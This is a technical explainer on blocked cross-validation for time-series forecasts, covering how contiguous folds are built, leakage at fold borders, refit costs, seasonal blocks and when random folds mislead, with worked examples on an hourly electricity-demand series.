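# Blocked cross-validation for time-series forecasts: how the splits are built, what the refits cost, and when the estimate can be trusted

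## What a forecast evaluation has to estimate

Blocked cross-validation estimates how accurately a forecasting model will predict values outside the data used to build it. The analyst cuts a time series, a sequence of values ordered by time, into K contiguous stretches called folds. The analyst then holds out one fold as test data, fits the model (estimates its parameters) using all the other folds, both earlier and later, and measures the forecast errors on the held-out fold. The analyst repeats this for each fold, and the average error across the K rounds is the estimate.

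Suppose we have an hourly series of T = 100,000 observations, such as about 11 years of a town's electricity demand, and a model that takes one minute to fit on the whole series. The model goes into use tomorrow. Its future errors can't be measured yet, so we have to estimate them from the 100,000 hours already on record.

### From a series to rows of data

Every forecast has an origin, which is the time of the last value available to the forecaster, and a horizon, which is the time from the origin to the hour being forecast. A forecast made at noon has a horizon of one hour if it is for one o'clock and 24 hours if it is for noon the next day.

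How much the recent past helps at a given horizon depends on autocorrelation, the correlation between values of a series at different times. If each hour's value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the correlation is 0.9 between values one hour apart, 0.28 at 12 hours and 0.08 at 24 hours. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that short-term dynamics may dominate a one-step forecast but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without its horizon, and the most accurate model can change from one horizon to another.

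A series is stationary in the everyday sense, found for instance in Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity*, if its mean, variance and autocorrelation structure do not change over time. MathWorld's *Stationary Time Series* gives a stricter definition, which requires the whole joint distribution to stay the same under any shift in time. The series with the factor 0.9 is stationary once the effect of its starting value has faded. With a factor of 1, it becomes a random walk, whose variance grows with every step. If the walk starts from a fixed value, its variance is ten times as large after 10,000 hours as after 1,000. Real electricity demand has daily and yearly cycles and usually a trend, so it is not stationary, though an analyst can often remove the regular part and model the remainder.

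Many forecasting models, from linear regression to neural networks, need a table of inputs and targets. Lag embedding turns the series into such a table, in which each row holds p consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. With p = 2, the six values 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 become four rows.

| Row | Inputs (older, newer) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 8 |
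| 4 | 6, 8 | 7 |

There are T − p rows, because the first p values lack a full set of predecessors. The value 4 occurs three times, once as a target and twice as an input. Any value with at least p values on each side of it occurs in p + 1 rows. With p = 24, the 100,000 hours yield 99,976 rows, and nearly every hour is in 25 of them.

### The target

A loss function puts a number on each forecast error. The usual choice is the squared error, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of its average, which brings the figure back to the units of the series. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 megawatts have squares that add up to 28, so the mean is 7 and the RMSE 2.65, against an average absolute error of 2. The single large miss supplies 25 of the 28. (Because of the square root, it matters when the averaging happens. Two equal folds with mean squared errors of 1 and 9 have RMSEs of 1 and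 3, which average 2, but the RMSE over both folds together is √5, or 2.24.)

Write ℓ for the loss and f_T for the model fitted to all T observations. The quantity to estimate is

L(T) = E[ℓ(f_T(x), y)],

where y is the value at some future hour, x holds the p values before it, and E stands for the expected value. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, calls this the deployment risk. The subscript is the awkward part. The model that goes into use has all 100,000 hours as training data, which leaves nothing to test it on.

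That model's error on its own training data can be computed without another fit, but it underestimates the error on new data. Fitting picks the parameters that make the training errors small, so the model matches some noise that will not recur. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the target of the most similar training row, normally has a training error of zero because each training row is most similar to itself. For linear regression, *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) discusses a classical correction, Mallows's C_p, which adds 2pσ²/n to the mean squared training error, where n is the number of rows, σ² the variance of the noise and p the number of coefficients (here one per lagged value). With 24 lags, the correction is a fifth of the noise variance for 240 rows and about 0.05 per cent of it for 99,976 rows, so a small linear model on a long series hardly needs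 it. Flexible models have no formula this simple, so analysts test them on data left out of the fit.

The learning curve shows how much accuracy a forecast loses when data are left out of training. It gives the expected forecast error L(n) as a function of the number n of training observations. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews evidence that many such curves follow a power law. Suppose L(n) = 1 + 20/√n, where the 1 is error from noise that no model can forecast.

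| Training observations | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.200 |
| 50,000 | 1.089 |
| 90,000 | 1.067 |
| 100,000 | 1.063 |

Testing a model fitted to 90,000 hours overstates the target by 0.3 per cent, and testing one fitted to half the series overstates it by 2.5 per cent. An estimate is called pessimistic if it is too high and optimistic if it is too low. Li proves that smaller training sets can only raise the estimate, provided that the series is stationary, that more data never increase the error, and that there is no leakage, meaning information about the test values that reaches the model through its training data. The second condition does not always hold, and Viering and Loog collect examples of learners whose error rises with additional data.

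The E in the definition can also mean two things. It can average over future values alone, with the fitted model held fixed, or also over all the training samples that the same process might have produced. Someone about to use one particular model wants the first average, but L(T) as Li defines it is the second, which is also what cross-validation estimates. For linear regression with independent observations and normal noise, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validation estimate is, given the inputs, statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and fresh noise would therefore estimate the first model's error just as well. With 100,000 observations and few parameters, the distinction matters little in practice, because the difference between the two targets shrinks faster than the uncertainty of the estimate.

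### Testing on data left out

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation randomly assigns n rows to K folds of n/K rows each. For each fold, the analyst fits the model to the other K − 1 folds and records the loss on every row of the fold left out. Each row gets one loss, from a model fitted without that row, and the estimate is the average of the n losses.

The procedure assumes that rows are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no row carries information about another and all rows come from the same distribution. Lag embedding violates independence because it reuses the same values in different rows. In the table above, the target of row 1 is an input of row 2, so a random split can put a test target into the training data. If the series is not stationary, the rows are not identically distributed either.

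Even with independent rows, the K results are correlated because the K models share most of their training data. With K = 10, any two models have eight of their nine training folds in common. Bates and colleagues ran a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, in which confidence intervals that ignored this correlation missed the true error 31 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10 per cent. With so few observations and far more inputs, the size of that failure does not carry over to a long hourly series, but the correlation behind it is not limited to small samples.

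O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that, to a first approximation, the variance of the K-fold estimate does not depend on K when the data are independent and identically distributed. For such data, adding folds mainly enlarges the training sets, which makes the estimate less pessimistic.

Forecasters have traditionally tested models on data that come after the data used to fit them. In a holdout, the analyst keeps the last part of the series for testing and fits the model to everything earlier. This takes one fit and imitates real use, where forecasts start after the last observation.

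Rolling-origin evaluation splits a time series into training data and later test data, then repeats the test several times, moving the split forward each time. Its variants differ in how much past data they use for training and how often they refit the model.

### Reporting an error and choosing a model

People use error estimates to predict how large a model's errors will be and to rank models. A grid operator who holds reserves against forecast errors needs the size of the expected error, while an analyst choosing among several candidate models needs only their ranking.

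Bias does more harm when an evaluation reports a model's loss than when it compares models. If every test model had too little training data, the estimated loss stays too high however many hours of data the analyst tests on, because more testing reduces only the random part of the error. In a comparison, a bias that all candidates share cancels. Two models with true losses of 1.06 and 1.08, both overstated by 0.03, get estimates of 1.09 and 1.11, so the better model still ranks first.

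Variance is the bigger problem when choosing between models. Differences between good candidates are often small, and picking the lowest of many noisy estimates favours the lucky ones. Li notes that if N candidates have unbiased estimates with standard deviation s, the winner can look better than it is by up to about s√(2 ln N). For 100 candidates and s = 0.01, that is 0.03, more than the difference between the two models just mentioned. Testing all candidates on the same hours helps a good deal, because a week that is hard to forecast raises every candidate's loss, and the increase largely cancels when the losses are compared. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work in which comparing two models is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of one.

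Bias does not always cancel when two models are compared, though. The flexible model from before has L(n) = 1 + 20/√n, and a simpler one might have L(n) = 1.07 + 2/√n. When both train on 100,000 hours, the flexible model has the lower L, 1.063 against 1.076. On 50,000 hours its L is higher, 1.089 against 1.079. Even with no noise, a scheme that trains on half the series would therefore pick the wrong model, while one that trains on 90,000 hours would pick the right one. Li expects such errors to favor models that are too simple.

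There is recent evidence that estimating forecast error and choosing a model can call for different validation schemes. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared schemes on 11 collections of time series with ten neural network architectures, training each network on many series at once. They withheld 30 per cent of the series in each collection until the final test. Schemes that split the data only along time gave slightly better estimates of the final error, but schemes that also tested on series absent from training led to the choice of models that forecast better. The second group plausibly benefited from the unfamiliar series in the final test. A single long series cannot be split this way.

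### One period or many fits

For the hourly series, a holdout on the last 10,000 hours requires one fit, which takes about a minute, but the estimate then rests on less than 14 months of test data. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that with only one test period, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a more appropriate one. The holdout covers every season, but it may include only one winter, and that winter may have been unusual.

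Correlation between losses also makes 10,000 test hours less informative than 10,000 independent ones. For stationary losses, Li gives the variance of the average loss as roughly σ²(1 + 2Σρ(d)) divided by the number of test hours, where σ² is now the variance of a single loss and ρ(d) is the correlation between losses d hours apart. If that correlation is 0.9 at one hour and fades as in the earlier example, the factor in brackets is 19, and 10,000 hours are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. One-step losses of a good model are usually much less correlated than that. Testing on all 100,000 hours instead of 10,000 cuts the standard error to about a third, whatever the factor.

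Testing on the whole series takes more fits than a single holdout. With K = 10 blocks of 10,000 hours, it takes ten fits, or about ten minutes. Moving the origin forward one hour at a time and refitting at each step would take 10,000 fits for the last 10,000 hours alone, close to a week of computing. *Greykite* (2022) recommends single steps in general for the most comprehensive evaluation, but accepts wider spacing and fewer splits for hourly data to reduce computing time. Analysts also usually have more than one model to test. With a hundred candidates, the holdout takes under two hours and the ten blocks take almost 17.

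## How the contiguous splits are built

Blocked cross-validation is K-fold cross-validation without shuffling. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, point out that shuffling is common but not an intrinsic part of cross-validation. Each block keeps its observations in their natural order, which breaks only where one block meets the next.

*On Cross-Validation for Predictor Evaluation in Time Series* (Snijders, 1988) compared two cross-validation procedures with a conventional one on simulated series, and the conventional one did at least as well. The test sets were uninterrupted stretches of the series. According to *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (Bergmeir, 2013), Snijders eventually suggested testing on the last block alone because that takes only one fit. *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir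 and Benítez, 2012) gave blocked cross-validation its present name and its strongest recommendation. After the experiments described in a later section, Bergmeir and Benítez wanted it to become the standard procedure.

### The procedure

1. Embed the series with p lags.
2. Cut the time axis into K contiguous blocks, and put each row in the block that contains its target.
3. Take one block as the test set and fit the model to all rows outside it, earlier and later.
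4. Forecast the targets in the test block and record the losses.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every block, then average the losses.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, gives a formula for the cuts. Number the times from 0 to T − 1 and the blocks from i = 0 to K − 1. Test block i then consists of the times

⌊iT/K⌋, …, ⌊(i+1)T/K⌋ − 1,

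where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the hourly series, block 0 runs from hour 0 to hour 9,999 and block 9 from hour 90,000 to hour 99,999. If K does not divide T, the block lengths differ by at most one. With T = 22 and K = 4 they are 5, 6, 5 and 6. The blocks can't overlap or miss a time, because the expression that ends one block also starts the next.

The position of the cuts is arbitrary, and a different position would give a slightly different estimate. *Beyond average warming* (2026), a study of temperature patterns within the day, reduces this dependence by repeating the procedure R times and moving all the cuts by a fraction of a block each time. With R = 5, the cuts in the hourly series would move by 2,000 hours at a time, and each hour would be in a test set five times. This would require 50 fits instead of ten. The shifts are cyclic, so after a shift one test set contains both the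 last and the first hours of the series.

### Twenty observations in four blocks

For example, with T = 20 observations numbered from 1, K = 4 blocks and p = 2 lags, the blocks are 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20. Lag embedding gives T − p = 18 rows, with observations 3 to 20 as targets. The table labels each row by the time of its target, so row 11 has observations 9 and 10 as inputs and observation 11 as its target.

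| Observations tested | Test rows | Training rows | Training rows with test values among their inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3–5 | 6–20 | 6, 7 |
| 6–10 | 6–10 | 3–5 and 11–20 | 11, 12 |
| 11–15 | 11–15 | 3–10 and 16–20 | 16, 17 |
| 16–20 | 16–20 | 3–15 | none |

When observations 6 to 10 are the test block, the model trains on 13 rows and forecasts five targets. Two of those targets, observations 9 and 10, still appear in the training data, but only as inputs. Row 11 has observations 9 and 10 as inputs, and row 12 has observations 10 and 11.

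Values also cross the border at the start of the block, where test row 6 uses observations 4 and 5 as inputs. This does no harm, because a model in real use also makes its first forecast from the last values of its training data.

With a horizon of one step, the first p training rows after each test block contain test values, except after the last block, which has no training data after it. In the hourly series with p = 24, this affects 24 of about 90,000 rows. *Canonical Trends* (2012), which forecasts web data with ten blocks, discards these rows. The section on the gap below covers whether to leave out more than p rows.

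The last split in the table is the same as a holdout on the final quarter of the series. In the first split, the model forecasts observations 3 to 5 with parameters fitted only to later data, which a forecaster could never have done at the time. The procedure relies on the relation between inputs and target being the same throughout the series.

### Embedding before or after the cut

The analyst can also cut the series first and then embed each remaining stretch separately, reversing the order of the steps above. With observations 6 to 10 held out, the stretches 1–5 and 11–20 yield training rows 3–5 and 13–20. Rows 11 and 12, which would overlap the held-out block, are never created, so they don't have to be deleted.

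Cutting first loses test rows if the test block is also embedded in isolation, because the block's first two values can then only serve as inputs. In the example, rows 6 and 7 drop out of the test, and over all four blocks, 12 of the 18 test rows remain. The hourly series would keep 99,760 of its 99,976 test rows, so the loss there hardly matters. It can also be avoided by using the observations just before the block as inputs for the first test rows.

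Deleting the test block and joining the two remaining stretches before embedding produces wrong training data, because observation 11 then directly follows observation 5. The training set gets one row with inputs 4 and 5 and target 11, and another with inputs 5 and 11 and target 12. Neither sequence occurs in the original series. Each interior test block creates p such rows.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to compare sequences built before and after the split. Under 10-fold cross-validation, the RMSE differed by up to 20.5 per cent. Short input windows and long lag steps made the leak worse. An effect that large would be surprising when only 24 rows in 90,000 overlap with the test block, so for contiguous blocks on a long series, it probably matters little whether the sequences are built before or after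 the split. It matters more when the series is short or there are many folds.

### Models that cannot skip a block

Holding out a middle block leaves a gap in the training data. A regression on lagged rows can still be fitted as usual, because the fitting algorithm treats each row as a separate case and the analyst only has to remove some rows from the table. Linear regression, nearest neighbours, tree ensembles and ordinary feed-forward networks all work this way.

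Other models step through the series one value at a time and carry something forward. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level, which it updates at each step as

level_t = α y_t + (1 − α) level_{t−1},

where y_t is the new observation and α a weight between 0 and 1. The level at time 11 depends on the level at time 10, and so on observations 6 to 10, which are off limits. ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) have the same difficulty if they include a moving-average part, because that part uses past forecast errors, and each error depends on the ones before it. Bergmeir contrasts both with autoregression on an embedded table, where withholding data is straightforward.

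One way to handle the gap left by a withheld block is to declare its values missing, if the software allows it. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA can both be written as state space models, in which an unobserved state, such as the level, evolves over time and produces the observations. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for these models, handles a missing value by moving the state forward without correcting it. Uncertainty about the state grows across the gap, so the next real observation gets more weight. De Jong (1988), in *A cross-validation filter for time series models*, derived a filter that computes cross-validation errors for any model of this class.

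Alternatively, the analyst can restart after the hole, treating the stretches before and after it as two series with the same parameters but separate starting levels. The analyst then chooses the parameters that minimise the combined errors of both series. For long blocks, the two methods give nearly the same result. If α is normally 0.1, the filter gives the first observation after a hole of 10,000 hours a weight of about 0.99, which is almost the same as restarting.

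Recurrent neural networks pass a hidden state from step to step, so users usually reset that state after the hole left by the test block. Many users, however, train these networks on fixed-length windows. Each window then acts like a row of the lag table, and users need to remove only the windows that overlap the test block.

Contiguous blocks are much easier to use with all these models than random folds. Holding out a contiguous test block leaves at most one gap of 10,000 hours in the hourly series, whereas holding out a random tenth of the hours would leave about 9,000 gaps, most of them one hour long. Bergmeir adds that scattered missing values can distort the autocorrelation function, which some methods use to choose their lags.

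### Forecasting inside a long test block

A test block of 10,000 hours contains 10,000 targets, but the block's length doesn't determine how far ahead the model has to forecast each one. Bergmeir distinguishes two ways of moving through a test set without refitting. With a rolling origin, each forecast uses the observed values up to the previous hour. With a fixed origin, the model receives no observed values after the block starts and has to use its own forecasts as inputs.

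In the small example, a rolling-origin forecast of observation 8 uses the real observations 6 and 7. A fixed-origin forecast of observation 8 is a three-step forecast that uses the forecasts of 6 and 7 instead.

The choice can change the result more than anything else in the set-up. Suppose the earlier series with the factor 0.9 has noise with a variance of 1, and the model has found the factor exactly. On a 10,000-hour block, the model's mean squared error is 1.00 one step ahead and 5.23 at 24 steps. If the same model forecasts the whole block from a fixed origin at its start, the average is 5.26. This is almost equal to the variance of the series, because almost all of those forecasts are for hours so far ahead that the last known value no longer helps.

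The forecasts inside the test block must match how they will be used. An operator who forecasts the next hour, every hour, needs one-step forecasts with observed lags. An operator who submits a schedule at midnight for the following day needs forecasts made each midnight for 1 to 24 hours ahead. A block of 10,000 hours contains 416 full days, so it gives about that many errors for each horizon. Forecasting the whole block from one fixed origin suits only someone who plans more than a year ahead without updates, and it gives a single error per horizon.

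Longer horizons also increase the number of training rows after the test block that contain test values. With 24 hourly lags as inputs, 24 such rows contain test values when the target is one hour after the last lag, and 47 do when it is 24 hours after. If each row has several future values as targets, a training row that starts before the test block can also have test values among its targets. *DeCo* (2026), a traffic forecasting paper that divides its training windows into contiguous blocks, therefore removes every training window that overlaps the held-out target times.

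There is an argument for scoring a test block as a unit when the aim is to choose a model. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) scored models by the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the held-out data, computed either jointly for all values in a block or separately for each value, ignoring the rest of the block. They simulated 500 series from a process with two lags and outside regressors, then used 10-fold cross-validation on contiguous blocks to choose between two simplified models, one of which was closer to the true process. Both scores did about equally well when the data were independent. As dependence grew, the separate scores became much more variable and picked the worse model more often, while the joint scores hardly changed.

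Cooper and colleagues conclude that scoring several held-out values jointly may be better for model selection, even if the model will only ever forecast one step. Joint scoring resembles one-step forecasting with observed lags because, by the chain rule of probability, a joint density is a product of terms that each predict one value from those before it. Scoring the values separately is more like forecasting them all from a fixed origin. The experiment covers only small samples and one family of Bayesian models, so the advantage may be smaller with 100,000 observations and squared errors.

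### Block length and seasons

A year has about 8,766 hours, so each block of 10,000 hours covers every season and includes about 51 days of the year twice. This makes the errors of different blocks roughly comparable. K = 11 would fit the year more closely, with blocks of 9,091 hours, less than two weeks longer than a year.

Shorter blocks can still be used. With K = 40, a block lasts 104 days and may fall entirely in winter, but the training set still includes about ten other winters. The fold errors will differ by season, which does not by itself mean the model is unstable.

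Contiguous blocks cause problems when the series covers few cycles. With one year of data and K = 4, a model tested on the winter block has no winter data in its training set. Roberts and colleagues (2017), who reviewed blocked cross-validation in ecology, warn that blocking can remove whole ranges or combinations of conditions from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate, and the estimate is too pessimistic if the model will only need to interpolate in real use. They add that such blocking can be useful when done deliberately to test a model meant for extrapolation.

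*Deep Particulate Matter Forecasting Model Using Correntropy-Induced Loss* (2021), on air pollution, arranges its blocks so that the training and validation sets each mix several seasons. The blocks can also be very small. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes blocked cross-validation as keeping whole days or weeks together in one fold. Assigning the days to folds at random spreads the seasons evenly, but it brings back many borders between training and test data. In the hourly series, a random tenth of the days forms about 375 separate runs, each followed by a training day. With 24 lags, about 9,000 training rows, a tenth of the training set, would contain test values, compared with 24 rows for one long block.

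### Preparing the data and averaging the losses

Anything the analyst estimates from data belongs inside step 3, with the fit. Before training a neural network, for instance, one usually subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training rows of the current split, so each input will have K slightly different pairs.

Using the whole series for scaling usually does little damage. If demand in one block of ten averages 50 megawatts more than in the rest, including that block shifts the mean by 5 megawatts. Using the whole series to select inputs is riskier. Among 1,000 candidate inputs that are pure noise, the best match in 200 independent rows will have a correlation of about 0.24 with the target. If the analyst selects that input using all the rows, the chance correlation is also present in the test blocks and makes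 the model look useful. With 100,000 independent rows, the best chance correlation is only about 0.01, so a long series gives some protection, though autocorrelation weakens it.

*4Cast Lab* (2026), which presents an open-source forecasting application, reports that a reviewer of an earlier design found that validation rows had some influence on data preparation and on which predictors the program kept. This could have made the validation scores too favourable, although the final test set was never involved. *DeCo* is stricter. For each block, its scalers use only permitted observations, and it fills in missing training inputs without using values from held-out times. It also sets aside the last tenth of the remaining windows to decide when to stop training, and deletes the windows that overlap with those too. Choosing the number of lags is also part of the fit, and *Canonical Trends* does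 this with a further 10-fold cross-validation inside each training set.

The last step is to average the losses, which can be done in two ways. Schnaubelt averages the losses within each block and then averages the K results. Pooling averages all the individual losses together. The two methods agree for squared errors when the blocks are the same size. They differ slightly in the small example because the first block has only three rows, each with a weight of 1/12 in the average of block averages and 1/18 in the pooled average.

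For RMSE the two differ even with equal blocks, as the earlier example of two folds with RMSEs of 1 and 3 showed. The exact relation is

(pooled RMSE)² = (average of the K RMSEs)² + variance of the K RMSEs,

with K, not K − 1, as the divisor in the variance. If ten blocks have RMSEs that average 50 megawatts with a standard deviation of 10, the pooled RMSE is 51. Averaging the separate RMSEs therefore never gives a higher figure than pooling, and the difference grows as the blocks become less alike. Someone who wants the RMSE of future forecasts should pool the squared errors and take the root once. The K separate values are still worth printing, since a single block with an error far above the rest points to an unusual period.

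### Two schemes called "blocked"

Most of the statistical literature uses "blocked cross-validation" for the procedure above, in which the training set is everything outside the test block. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) is one example. Usage varies more outside that literature. The documentation of an R function called *Blocked Cross-Validation Splits* uses the term for a form of rolling-origin evaluation in which the training set is only the data before the test block. Some authors use it for a scheme that trains and tests inside each block separately.

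Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (August 2026) use the word in this last sense in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*. They cut their record into three blocks, train on the first 90 per cent of each block and test on its final 10 per cent. No data from one block enters the training set of another. They also include what this report calls blocked cross-validation, with K = 5, which they call sequential k-fold.

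The two schemes train on very different amounts of data. The table compares them on the hourly series, using the learning curve from the first section, L(n) = 1 + 20/√n, which gives a target of L(100,000) = 1.063. It does not account for the few rows lost at the borders.

| Scheme | Fits | Training hours per fit | Test hours in total | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything outside the block, K = 10 | 10 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 1.067 |
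| Train and test inside each block, K = 3, 90:10 | 3 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1.115 |
| Train and test inside each block, K = 10, 90:10 | 10 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1.211 |

On this curve, the estimate overstates the target by 4.9 per cent when training stays inside each of three blocks and by 13.9 per cent with ten blocks, compared with 0.3 per cent when training uses everything outside the held-out block. Increasing K enlarges the training sets in ordinary blocked cross-validation but shrinks them when training stays inside separate blocks.

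Chittamuru and colleagues accept the smaller training sets because training always precedes testing within a block, and because the folds share no data, so the spread of their results shows how consistently a model performs across separate voyages, missions or seasons. They call the sequential scheme only partially time-aware, since most of its models train on some data from after the test period. Their argument is reasonable for a record made up of distinct regimes, but a model trained on one year or less is a poor guide to how a model trained on the full 11 years will perform.

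Their data came from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*, which recorded fuel flow once per second. Filtering for steady cruising left about 3.9 million records from August 2024 to June 2025. The inputs were speed, wind, waves and draft, with no lagged fuel values. The researchers tuned five regression models under each of three time-ordered schemes, the third of which was an expanding window. They also fitted a sixth model that needed no tuning, and tested all the models on one later period.

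They also compared a random split of the records with a chronological one, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the mean. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.99 on the random split and −0.36 on the chronological one. XGBoost, which adds up trees in sequence, fell from 0.98 to −0.10, while the penalised linear models improved. Different conditions in the later period may explain part of these falls, in addition to the near-identical records from neighbouring seconds in the random split.

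Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, had a lower squared error on the later period than either tree model under all three time-ordered schemes. This held whether the models were tuned inside three separate blocks or on all the data outside the test block.

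## Why random splits leak information, and when they do not

Random K-fold cross-validation scatters the test hours over the whole series, so nearly all of them are next to a training hour. With K = 10, the chance that both neighbours of a test hour are also in the test fold is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so about 99 per cent of test hours have an adjacent training hour. With ten contiguous blocks, the only hours that have one are those on either side of the K − 1 = 9 borders between blocks, which is 2(K − 1) = 18 hours out of 100,000.

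| | Random folds, K = 10 | Contiguous blocks, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount of later training data per test hour | 45,000 hours | 45,000 hours |
| Test hours with an adjacent training hour | about 99,000 | 18 |
| Test hours with a later training hour at most 24 hours away | practically all | 216 |
| Average distance to the next later training hour, if there is one | 1.1 hours | about 5,000 hours |

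Both schemes train on the same amount of data from after the test hours. They differ in how far away those data are.

A deliberately bad model shows how much the distance can matter. Take the series from the first section, in which each hour equals 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, and give a nearest-neighbour model the time as its only input. The model then forecasts each hour by copying the training hour closest to it in time. With random folds this is nearly always an adjacent hour, and the mean squared error is about 1.06. With contiguous blocks it is about 10.5. In real use the model can only copy the last hour on record, and for forecasts more than a few days ahead its mean squared error is also about 10.5. The random folds make the model look ten times better than it is. (Always forecasting the mean of the series would give 5.26.)

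The figure of 1.06 is relevant to a different task, filling in hours missing at random from the record. The neighbouring hours would then be available, so random folds would imitate the task well. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this. Apart from the effect of smaller training sets, cross-validation is unbiased if the test data have the same statistical relation to the training data as the new data will have to the data on record. Correlation alone therefore does not bias the estimate. With records from several cities, ordinary cross-validation works for predicting further observations from the same cities under the same conditions. It fails if each city's effect will have changed by the time of the prediction, because the training folds then contain a kind of information about the test values that will be unavailable in real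 use.

### Li's bound on the harm from later data

Li turned the role of distance into a theorem. Suppose that no loss exceeds M in absolute value, and that the nearest later training row comes d steps after the test row. Imagine that an independent copy takes the place of all the later training data, with the same distribution but no connection to the test row or anything before it. This changes the expected loss on the test row by at most

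2M β(d),

where β(d) is the mixing coefficient of the series at distance d.

The mixing coefficient β(d) measures how strongly the part of a series before a cut is tied to the part that starts d steps after it. An event that involves both parts, such as a cold spell in each, has one probability under the true joint distribution and another if the parts keep their own distributions but are independent. β(d) is the largest difference between these two probabilities, over all such events and all positions of the cut. It is 0 if the two parts are independent and can't exceed 1. In a series whose dependence on its past fades over time, β(d) falls towards 0 as d grows.

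The proof relies on coupling, which means constructing two random objects together so that they coincide as often as possible. By a lemma that Berbee published in 1979, there is an independent copy of the later training data that is identical to the real data except with a probability of at most β(d). Whenever the two are identical, they produce the same fitted model and the same loss. Otherwise the losses are at most 2M apart, since each lies between −M and M. Multiplying this largest possible difference by its probability gives the bound. The copy replaces all the later data in one go, which is why the bound contains the distance to the nearest row but not the number of rows. (The amount of later data does matter in Li's inequality on training size and test coverage, which a later section explains.)

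For lagged data, the bound is useful with contiguous blocks but useless with random folds. In the 0.9 series with normal noise and p = 24, rows up to 24 steps apart share at least one value. Two independent rows would almost never do so, which makes β(d) equal to 1 at these distances. The bound is then 2M, which is already the largest possible difference between two losses that lie between −M and M. Beyond 24 steps, β(d) falls quickly. An upper limit that Li derives from information theory is 0.04 at 48 steps and 0.003 at 72.

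The coefficient averages at most 0.003 over a block of 10,000 test hours. With random folds, almost every test row has a training row within the next 24 hours, and the average is 1. Random folds may still do no damage, because 2Mβ(d) is only an upper limit. The limit also doesn't show whether the estimate is too optimistic or too pessimistic, although leakage usually makes it too optimistic in practice. Squared errors have no maximum, so the theorem strictly covers them only if the analyst caps them.

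### An experiment on pure noise

To show the difference on data, Li generated a series of T = 3,000 independent, normally distributed returns, where a return is the gain or loss on an asset over one period. The target at each time was the sum of the next 20 returns. The inputs were four exponential moving averages of past returns, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 periods. Because past returns contain no information about future ones in this series, the true correlation between any forecast and its target is zero.

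Li used a nearest-neighbour model and averaged the results over eight random series. The last three schemes in the table also leave 20 periods unused between training and test data.

| Scheme | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold with gaps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Rolling origin, ten test blocks | +0.017 | 0.015 |
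| Holdout on the last 20 per cent | +0.044 | 0.028 |

A correlation of 0.3 would be exceptionally high for real asset returns, and here it comes entirely from how the data were split. Two targets one period apart share 19 of their 20 returns, so their correlation is 0.95. For targets d periods apart, the correlation is (20 − d)/20, falling to zero at d = 20. The moving averages also change slowly, so the training point with the most similar inputs is often right next to the test point in time. The model then copies a target nearly identical to the one it has to forecast.

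With five contiguous blocks, only test points within 19 periods of a border have targets that overlap with training targets. There are 8 × 19 = 152 of these points, about 5 per cent of the series, and their effect is too small to distinguish from noise. The holdout has no leakage, but its estimate was further from the true value of zero than the estimate from the contiguous folds, plausibly because it tests on only 600 points.

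Li then left out every training point within g periods of the test point, on both sides, and gradually increased g.

| Periods left out on each side (g) | Reported correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.340 |
| 2 | +0.134 |
| 4 | +0.071 |
| 6 | +0.040 |
| 8 | +0.023 |
| 10 | +0.012 |
| 12 | +0.004 |
| 14 | 0.000 |

The false correlation disappears well before the targets stop overlapping. With g = 4, the closest remaining target still shares 15 of its 20 returns with the test target, a correlation of 0.75, yet the reported figure is only 0.071. Once the closest points in time are removed, the most similar inputs probably come increasingly from unrelated periods that happen to have similar averages.

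The experiment is close to a worst case, because a nearest-neighbour model gives all the weight to a single training point. In a linear regression on the same four inputs, a training point next to the test point would typically have a weight of about 4/2,400, or 0.2 per cent, so the regression could copy very little even with 19 overlapping targets on each side.

### Random folds for autoregressive models

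Random folds can still work for time series. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided the models' errors are uncorrelated. This happens, for example, when the model contains a more suitable model as a special case. A regression on 24 lags does so if only the last three lags matter, because it can set the other 21 coefficients to zero. The paper supports this argument with a simulation, described in a later section.

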